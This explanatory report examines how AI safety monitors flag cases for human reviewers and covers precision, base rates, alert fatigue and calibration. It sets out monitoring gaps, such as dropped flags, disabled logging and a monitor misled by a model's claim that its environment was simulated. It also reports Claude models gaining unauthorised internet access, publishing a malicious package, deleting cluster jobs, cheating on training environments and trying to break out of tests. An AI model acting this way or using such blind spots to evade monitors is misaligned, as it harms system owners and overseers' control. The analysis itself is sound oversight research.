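# How AI safety monitors should justify their flags to human reviewers

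## How a monitor's flag reaches a human reviewer

Companies that offer large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, also run automated monitors over them. A monitor scores a model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Misuse is harm that a person does with the model's help, such as writing malware, while misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised action by the model itself. Misbehaviour matters more now that models work as agents, running commands and editing files for hours with nobody watching. In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* listed monitoring among five practices that developers rely on against the worst misuse, along with filtering training data, post-training, access control and testing before release.

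A flag is a monitor's signal that a case may need attention. Security and fraud teams call it an alert. Some flags go to a reviewer, a person who makes the first decision on the case, which is called triage. A justification is anything sent with the flag to support it, such as a score, the surrounding conversation, highlighted words, a quotation or a written reason. People can read only a small fraction of the traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company's classifiers must handle trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

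### Three kinds of monitor

A trained text classifier is a model tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It reads a conversation and returns a score for each category of harm it covers, usually between 0 and 1. Unless more information is added, a reviewer sees only the category and the score. Anthropic builds classifiers by fine-tuning Claude or only prompting it, and can run several at once, each for a different type of violation. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess images and audio as well as text.

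A probe is a small classifier whose input is not text but a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes take activations from a layer near the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduce them to one score (a later section explains how) and compare it with a threshold. Running a second, comparably capable language model over every conversation could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. The best probes performed about as well as a language-model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, a probe outputs only a number, with no explanation in words.

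The last kind of monitor is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model that receives written instructions together with the material to judge. Kramár and colleagues combined each conversation with a fixed detection prompt and extracted a decision from the model's reply, so this monitor needs no threshold. Only this kind can easily write out a reason for its flag, if the company asks for one.

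### From the first filter to a verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script that exploits a known flaw in a mail server. The request could come from a criminal or from a security tester hired to break in, and both might type the same words.

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a cheap probe scores each request first. The request passes if its score is below a lower threshold, and the system treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper one. A prompted language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade could also outperform the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost.

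As a side effect of this design, the highest-scoring flags may come with the least explanation. If the mail-server request scores very high, it skips the language model and reaches the reviewer with only a number. If it scores in the middle, a language model looks at it first and could add a sentence or two of explanation.

The flag then waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it. OpenAI's statement *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess the content, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent. In the mail server case, the reviewer might find earlier messages about a client's contract or about selling stolen mailboxes. The reviewer dismisses the flag, investigates further or escalates it to someone with more authority, and action may follow.

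Flags for misbehaviour go through similar stages. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a pipeline that monitors the company's internal use of its own agents. One of the main monitors, a prompted model that reads both prompts and replies, flags about 1% of the items it checks. A second stage discards 95% of those flags, leaving roughly one monitored item in 2,000. Software then summarises what remains and picks out the most worrying cases. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's run) a week.

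The filters can also drop flags for real problems. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the pipeline passed neither on to a researcher. Anthropic says this is probably because the second stage concentrates on pathways to serious catastrophe. Even a good justification would not have helped, because no reviewer received the flags.

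### Blocking now or reviewing later

Only some monitors send their flags to a human reviewer. A blocking monitor can stop a model's reply or action before it takes effect. One example is the "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As Anthropic describes it, a classifier evaluates each proposed action that no explicit rule already allows. If the action matches a block rule, the classifier denies it, and the agent receives the outcome and the reason and carries on with something else. After three denials in a row, the user sees a dialog asking whether to approve. The justification therefore goes to the agent and then perhaps to the user, and company staff need not see it.

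Other blocking monitors also alert a person. After the incidents described below, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to break out of its test environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Offline monitors review stored transcripts. They cannot prevent the first harm, but they can use a slower and more expensive model and look across many conversations. Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries by account, which can expose an influence operation whose individual messages all look innocent.

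Offline monitoring depends on what the company samples and keeps. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's offline monitors covered ranged from all extended-thinking replies in the common agent set-ups, to 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. The commentary also describes a worse gap. For eleven months, the company's outside contractors used its models without the classifiers that block biological-weapons content, and the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging of flags. As a result, no flags from about 133 million exchanges reached review. A later search with Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 62 transcripts that were not deliberate safety tests and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

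Privacy protections, however, can limit what a reviewer sees. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. If none of a conversation is kept, a reviewer can see only what is sent with the flag.

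### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's largest published search shows how sharply the number of cases can shrink. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In the tests, a model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

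*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents, which Anthropic had found in July in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search overlooked a batch of runs that also had internet access. The batch contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and stayed hidden until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No monitor misjudged that incident in July, because the search did not include it.

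Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from security tests, many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It sent 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents comprised seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, that is about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed and one in 69 million of all those searched.

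Nobody could have done the second stage by hand. At one minute per transcript, one reviewer would need more than 75 working years to get through 9.2 million transcripts, and the runs behind the incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The search found four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. This is a fair but small test of the system, and it can't measure how much the search missed. Claude never saw the other 472 million transcripts, so any harmful run that left no address in its record would have been excluded before Claude could review it. Claude was also judging transcripts of Claude models, a problem better discussed alongside written reasons. The search also took place after the incidents. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the oldest incident disclosed by then had gone undetected for about three months, and that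 nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A few terms describe how well a monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones. This table uses invented counts for a monitor that scores 10,000 transcripts.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

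The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. A false positive is a flag on a harmless case. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 278, or about 29%.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false. In the table, the false-positive rate is 2%, but 71% of the flags a reviewer sees are false. That share rises as harm gets rarer, even if the monitor stays the same.

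### What a reviewer decides and what mistakes cost

At triage, a reviewer can dismiss a flag, investigate it or escalate it. Responses to confirmed misuse range from a warning to closing the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted up to August 2026, also describes strengthening safeguards and, where appropriate, sharing intelligence with the authorities and other companies.

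A case from August 2026 shows the harm both errors could do. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a user told Claude on a Friday that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. Anthropic may have reported a customer to the police over a joke, or taken four days to report a serious threat. It has published no threshold for such referrals.

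When a monitor wrongly flags a model for misbehaviour, no customer is treated unfairly, but the mistake wastes engineers' time or halts useful work, which can still be expensive. Anthropic keeps its cyber classifiers out of cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much. On the three incident transcripts it tested, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

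Wrongly dismissing a true flag can do more lasting damage, because the same model keeps running elsewhere and the same fault can keep shaping it. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some flags on training environments, the exercises on which a model practises for reward, as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. To see the effect of such flaws, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

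Anthropic reasons that any single miss matters less because a model that misbehaves once will probably do so again, which gives an offline monitor several chances to catch it. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*, independently. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which falls towards 37% as *n* grows. This argument depends on the attempts being independent and on the first one being recoverable. It does not apply to misuse, where a user may need to succeed only once.

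### What a justification can answer

A justification may cover why the monitor flagged the case, whether the case is truly harmful, or what to do next. These are easy to confuse, and a company that promises to explain its flags may mean any one of them.

In the 481-million-transcript search, the first stage flagged transcripts that contained something like a web address. This fully explains each flag but gives a reviewer almost no information about harm. The worst incident was settled by evidence that the model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and that 15 systems had installed it.

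Even an accurate account of a monitor's grounds can mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor over that incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A reviewer given only the monitor's grounds would have made the same mistake.

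Still, knowing what triggered the monitor can save a reviewer a lot of reading. In another of the incidents, the model first came upon the outside company's system at action 1,816. If the flag points to that action, the reviewer can skip the 1,815 before it, even if the flag doesn't explain why the monitor reacted there.

Deciding what to do about a flag is separate from judging the harm. Deleting the cluster jobs was a real violation of what users wanted, yet Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. A reviewer who is right about the harm may still need to know who owns the system and whether anyone can undo the damage.

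The central question is whether reviewers need to know why a monitor fired to judge whether a case is harmful. If the evidence in the case is enough, companies can use monitors that nobody can explain and focus on sending reviewers better evidence. If reviewers also need an explanation, the single number a probe gives them is a drawback that its running cost doesn't reflect.

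## False alarms: how many there are and what they do to reviewers

Whether reviewers expect a flag to be right depends on how often the monitor's earlier flags were right. When a monitor looks for rare harm, most of its flags are usually wrong, even if the monitor is very good, because harmless cases so outnumber harmful ones that even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

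### Precision when harm is rare

Bayes' rule gives precision from the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* conversations, *bN* are harmful, and the monitor flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the monitor flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. In the ratio of true flags to all flags, *N* cancels:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With the invented monitor of the previous section, where *b* was 1%, *r* 80% and *f* 2%, this gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0198), or 29%. Dividing true flags by false flags gives a form that is easier to reason with:

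true flags / false flags = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

The first factor depends on the traffic, while the second, recall divided by the false-positive rate, depends on the monitor. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a monitor that already catches half of all harmful cases can at most double this ratio by improving recall. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by a hundred. For half of its flags to be correct, a monitor needs a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate of harmful cases.

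Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false. He concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still count this constraint among the main causes of alert fatigue.

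### An example with 100 million conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's strictest monitors, which stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A simple probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate text classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas the previous generation had refused 0.38%.

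At the new flag rate, a monitor that scores 100 million conversations raises 50,000 flags. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those. It then flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, so its precision is 900 / 50,000, or 1.8%, and it raises about 55 false flags for every true one. At the older flag rate with the same recall, it would raise 380,000 flags, of which 900 would be true.

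The base rate and recall here are assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness by having people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, and nobody found a single method that reliably drew detailed answers to all the target questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful conversations the system catches in ordinary traffic. The base rate makes an even larger difference, as this table shows for 90% recall.

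| Assumed share of harmful conversations | True flags | Precision at a 0.05% flag rate | Precision at a 0.38% flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 18% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 1.8% | 0.24% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.18% | 0.024% |

A company can't easily find out which row it is in. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 contains about one harmful conversation, and somebody would have to read the whole sample to find it.

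The Constitutional Classifiers system refuses flagged exchanges instead of sending them to human reviewers, so its false positives deny users an answer but take no reviewer time. If a company sent all 50,000 flags to reviewers, checking them at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years for one full-time person. Reviewers would spend more than four and a half hours for each true flag they found.

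Monitors that feed a review queue can have a higher false-positive rate than monitors that block customers, because a false positive only wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026), Claude rates the safety of each conversation it has just had, with a false-positive rate of 1%. On 100 million mostly harmless conversations, that is about a million false flags. The monitor's precision need not be worse than that of a monitor for nuclear weapons requests, because it looks for many kinds of potential harm, which together are far more common. Nobody is going to read a million flags, so reviewers need the priority score that the assessment includes.

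A second automated stage helps because harmful exchanges are more common in the traffic it checks. In an earlier two-stage version of the Anthropic system, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If that tenth contains nearly all the harmful exchanges, harm is almost ten times as common there as in all traffic. The second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same innocent chemistry homework, the second stage removes few of the first stage's false positives. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers seem to pick up complementary signals, which is one reason to combine them.

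### What OpenAI reports about live traffic

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier, free to vetted organisations, that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company estimated, from images users had uploaded, that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse. The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on how to understand precision in live traffic.

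These are two descriptions of the same improvement. If the number of true flags stays the same and the total number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. Precision could have doubled from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, and the reviewer's job would be very different in each case. Either way, the reviewer looks at about half as many images to find the same abuse, which matters a great deal when the images can harm the reviewer.

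Early users of the classifier reported absolute figures. At fal, a platform for image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are not directly comparable, because fal's covers only high-confidence flags, the two companies have different users, and a ban is a different verdict from a confirmation. A monitor's precision depends on the traffic it screens and the threshold it uses, so one company's figure may be far off for another.

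A classifier with high precision can still have serious gaps. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They praise OpenAI for publishing this, since other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable cards. Reviewers could not have found the gap from their queue, because the missed images never entered it.

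### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks and triage security alerts, have dealt with many alerts and rare attacks for decades. Researchers have studied these teams more closely than they have studied reviewers at AI companies.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The respondents split almost evenly on whether those systems are inadequate at detecting attacks. The 99% in the title is a lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, and the analyst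 added that "we still have to look at them".

The interviewed analysts use "false positive" for two different things. A false alarm is an alert with no real security event behind it. One centre's customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly detects what it was built to detect, but in circumstances that turn out to be legitimate. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run them. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers.

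*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports 18 interviews with SOC analysts and managers, who were less troubled by false positives than researchers had assumed. According to Alahmadi and colleagues' summary, interviewees had other problems, such as poor visibility of the machines they protected, clumsy tools and too little training. The reason may be that analysts who regard a benign trigger as a tool doing its job don't complain about false positives, even when their queue is full of alerts that lead nowhere. However, both this study and Alahmadi and colleagues' own are small and rely on what people chose to tell an interviewer.

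For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Of the alerts they classified, 48.91% were benign triggers, 27.37% were failed attack attempts, and 0.01% came from successful attacks. They could not find a cause for the other 23.72%. Judging by the counts behind these percentages, the breakdown covers the roughly 14 million alerts from December 2020 onward, when the centre received about 25,000 a day.

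The precision of this system therefore depends on what counts as harmful. It is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and above 27% if failed attempts count too. AI companies also have to decide whether to count failed attempts. A user who asks Claude for a nerve agent recipe and gets a refusal has done no damage, but few companies would call a flag on that request false. Two companies with identical monitors could report precision figures that differ by orders of magnitude because they define harm differently.

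Authorised break-in tests by outside firms made up 38% of the benign triggers at the supercomputing centre. The mail-server request in the previous section could be a benign trigger of the same kind. A monitor that flags the request has interpreted it correctly but lacks information about whether the person making it is authorised.

The successful attacks were also hard to spot among the alerts that did reach the centre. Of the 11 in about four years, seven triggered alerts and four triggered none, so the system's recall, counted by attack, was 64%. One attack, in which somebody used one of the centre's own accounts to mine cryptocurrency, was connected to a single alert among 24,921. These data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, which is a narrow base for general conclusions, but they are real measurements and are consistent with Axelsson's arithmetic.

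### What analysts ask for

Alahmadi and colleagues drew up five properties that an alarm should have. It should be reliable, meaning that its rule doesn't depend on things that change constantly, such as an attacker's web address, and isn't so broad that almost anything matches. It should be explainable, and it should be analytical, meaning that it helps answer the questions analysts ask while investigating, such as whether the activity is still going on. It should be contextual, meaning that it incorporates knowledge of the network and the business. And it should be transferable, so that each organisation can adapt it to its own systems.

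Analysts complain strongly about poorly explained alerts. Some commercial tools send an alert with a one-sentence description and keep the logic secret. One incident responder said it is hard to respect an alarm if the tool does not show why it fired. Analysts then have to search for the name of the rule or inspect the raw network data, and they leave some alerts unanswered because nobody can tell whether anything happened.

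In the examples that analysts settled, however, the deciding information usually came from outside the tool. One team investigated heavy traffic between its customer and another company until somebody discovered that the customer had just bought that company. Another worried about a network that had stopped sending traffic, then learned that the customer's staff did not work on Fridays. A third found a flood of unusual traffic from a new security tool that the networking team next door had installed without telling anyone. An honest explanation of the detection rule would not have settled any of these cases.

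So the interviews give some support both to the view that reviewers need to know why a monitor fired and to the view that they don't. Analysts want to know, and they trust an alarm less when they can't find out. But for benign triggers, which they say are the majority, the reason for the alarm is often correct but irrelevant. Alahmadi and colleagues also asked people what would help, which people often misjudge, and did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better verdicts.

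### Surveys from companies that sell the remedy

Many figures about false alarms come from security vendors and are weak evidence. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports a Vectra survey of hundreds of security professionals, in which respondents said that false positives from their tools were burning them out and letting real threats through. Vectra sells threat detection, and one of its vice presidents presented the results. Bitdefender, another vendor, argues for more precise alerts in *Every Hour SOCs Run, 15 Minutes Are Wasted on False Positives*, using figures from a study by the Ponemon Institute and the security company Devo.

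Besides having a commercial interest behind them, these surveys ask people to estimate lost time or describe a feeling, and neither measures alerts. A respondent who counts benign triggers as false positives will give a very different number from one who doesn't, even if they do the same job. People who are fed up with their tools may also be more willing to answer a survey about them. The general direction is probably right, since the Oxford interviews and the supercomputing data agree with it, but a precise figure such as 15 minutes in every hour deserves little weight.

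Academic work has a related weakness in that few studies test methods under real working conditions. Ndichu and colleagues grade the studies in their survey by how close they come to real operations, and only a small subset of the 87 core studies involved a working security operations center (SOC). Most tested methods on public datasets or simulations, which leave out the fatigue and alert backlog that analysts face.

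### How false alarms change the response

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows from handling many alerts, most of them false. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues propose ways to measure it, including the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the fall in an analyst's accuracy during a shift, *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the accuracy after *t* hours. They also list habits that overloaded analysts fall into, such as writing blanket rules to suppress alerts, skimming by severity and trusting the tool's severity rating too much. An attacker who learns these habits can exploit them. The survey's SOC evidence for the fall in accuracy comes mainly from Alahmadi's interviews and practitioners' reports, so it mostly shows what analysts believe happens to them.

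The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to an alarm after earlier ones have proved false. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelling them. The volunteers reacted with less fear to the next threat. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were true, a pattern known as probability matching.

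Matching the share of flags investigated to their precision is a poor strategy. Let *p* be the precision, *C* the loss from checking a flag, and *M* the loss from missing a true case. Checking a flag is worthwhile whenever *pM* is greater than *C*. If nothing distinguishes the flags from one another, a reviewer should therefore check either every flag or none. At 1.8% precision, checking is worthwhile if *M* is more than about 56 times *C*, and for a weapons request the ratio must be far higher than that. A team that matched its response to precision would still investigate fewer than 2 flags in 100 and miss nearly all of the 900 true ones.

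Real reviewers will probably do better, because they can look at some of the evidence before deciding how much effort to spend. But people can still miss what they are looking for, especially when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search pictures for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching a transcript is a different task from searching a picture, but a reviewer who has cleared 55 harmless conversations in a row may well read the next one expecting it to be harmless too.

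In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on as normal when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found in an experiment that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both, although one would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance. An aid prone to misses mainly reduced reliance.

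Reliance is mostly forced at an AI company because no team can read the 99.95% of conversations that a strict monitor leaves unflagged. Reviewers have to treat those conversations as safe, whether or not they believe they are. Their compliance with flags can change, however, and it can do so without anyone noticing, because a wrongly dismissed flag looks the same in the records as a rightly dismissed one unless the company plants known harmful cases in the queue.

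The cry-wolf effect doesn't always occur. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones. One plausible reason is that controllers can see both aircraft on their own screens and judge the danger for themselves. If so, this supports sending reviewers evidence they can check quickly. But these alerts were right about half the time, which is excellent by the standards of the table above, and the finding may not hold at a precision of 2%.

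When reviewers miss a real alarm, it is hard to tell afterwards whether earlier false alarms were the cause. In the best-known security case, attackers stole credit card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. A $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Security staff had also switched off the feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust bred by false alarms could explain both the inaction and the disabled feature, but a bad handover between the two offices could also explain the inaction.

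### What AI companies have disclosed

The training environment flags described in the previous section, which Anthropic's reviewers dismissed, are the clearest published case so far of people at an AI company getting true flags wrong. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that by that spring it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide on every environment the monitors flagged, and new faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to ways of cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

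The cry-wolf effect doesn't explain the dismissals very well. More than one environment in ten had faults, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the example, so low base rates alone would not have filled the queue with false flags. Anthropic does not say how many flags reviewers dismissed or why. A backlog, pressure to keep training on schedule and loose rules for dismissing a flag would each be enough to produce the same result. The company's response addresses more than one of these causes. Besides tightening the criteria for dismissal, it expects its monitoring staff and the owners of the environments to work together on precision. Stricter criteria alone would slow every dismissal, including the correct ones, and a team with a backlog would fall further behind.

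Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One woman, whom the article calls Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living. Even a correct verdict can be useless if it arrives after the person has come to harm. Delays also build up quickly. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and a team clears 900, 3,000 are waiting after 30 days, and a new flag at the back of the queue waits more than three days.

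Neither disclosure shows how reviewers' accuracy changes with the number of false flags, which would be the most useful thing to know. AI companies could measure this from their own records of verdicts. Until they publish such figures, the case that false alarms harm their reviewers' judgement rests on analogy with security operations centres and on laboratory experiments. The time reviewers lose to false alarms is the number of false alarms multiplied by the average time spent on each.

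### What a justification can relieve

A good justification reduces the time a team spends on each flag. If a quotation or a summary cut the average from five minutes to one, the 50,000 flags in the example would take about 830 hours instead of 4,200. Removing four flags in five would save the same amount of time, but the effect on reviewers would be different. With faster reviews alone, 98% of the flags would still be false, and what the alarm experiments suggest about people's expectations would still apply.

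A justification can also make verdicts more accurate, which is especially important when precision is low. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and correctly clear 98% of the false ones. They would confirm 810 harmful conversations and 982 harmless ones, so more than half of the users they acted against would be innocent. If better evidence let them clear 99.8% of the false flags, the wrongly confirmed conversations would fall from 982 to about 98. A justification that merely sounds convincing can do harm, because even a small rise in the share of false flags that reviewers accept would leave the true ones far outnumbered.

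The information a reviewer needs depends on why the flag is wrong. If the monitor has misread something, as with the furniture shop, a highlighted phrase lets the reviewer see the mistake in seconds. If the flag is a benign trigger, the phrase only confirms that the monitor read it correctly, and the reviewer needs the client's contract or the account's history. A justification that explains the monitor's decision is therefore most useful for false alarms in the narrow sense. Nobody has published the proportions of misreadings and benign triggers for AI monitors. Requests about security, chemistry and medicine seem likely to produce many benign triggers, because professionals and criminals use the same words.

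Justifications are a limited remedy for false alarms. If software can read information that reliably separates true flags from false ones, the company could usually give that information to the monitor or to a second stage, and the false flags would never reach a person. For example, if the same authorised tester sets off the monitor every week, the remedy is to record the authorisation, because even an excellent explanation of each flag would waste reviewers' time. Justifications are then needed for cases that require human judgement and those the company does not want software to decide alone.

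Raising the threshold removes false flags, but it also removes some true ones, which reviewers will then never see. A lasting improvement has to come from a monitor that better separates true cases from false ones, another stage that makes different mistakes, or information about users that the monitor did not have. Without one of these, a reviewer who triages 100 flags a day at 1.8% precision will find about two true ones, however well the monitor explains each flag.

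## Scores, priorities and context: what reviewers use first

A reviewer with a hundred flags, of which perhaps two are true, has to decide which to open and how long to spend on each. A likelihood score, a place in the queue and a few facts about the user all help with that decision, though none of them explains why the monitor fired. They are also easy to provide, since even a probe, which outputs only a number, can supply the score, and the company's own records contain many of the facts.

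### How a score of 0.9 can mean 8%

A score is calibrated if it equals the share of cases with that score that are truly harmful:

P(harmful | score = *s*) = *s*

Of all conversations that score 0.9, 90% should be harmful. A monitor can meet this standard in testing and fall far short of it in use, because test sets often contain a far higher share of harmful examples than live traffic does. Suppose a monitor scores 9% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones at 0.9. Half the test set is harmful, but only 1% of live traffic is.

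| | Harmful, scored 0.9 | Harmless, scored 0.9 | Share harmful at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of 20,000 | 900 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 90% |
| Live traffic of 100,000 | 90 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | 8.3% |

Only the base rate has changed. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, about 1 in 11,000 of those scored 0.9 would be.

The correction is short. Let *b* be the base rate in the data on which the monitor was calibrated, *b*′ the base rate in live traffic, and *p* the corrected probability. Then

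*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

For *s* = 0.9, *b* = 50% and *b*′ = 1%, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/99, or 1/11, so *p* is 1/12, the 8.3% in the table. The correction multiplies every score's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of one monitor's flags. The correction matters when someone reads the score as a probability, or compares flags from monitors that look for harms that aren't equally common.

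The formula is reliable only if harmful and harmless cases in live traffic resemble those in the test set. It also requires the live base rate, which a company can't easily find out. Counting reviewers' verdicts is more direct. If reviewers read a random 200 of the flags that score about 0.9 and confirm 16, the company can label that band 8%. Sixteen confirmations give only a rough estimate (the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 13%), and any reviewer mistakes also affect the label.

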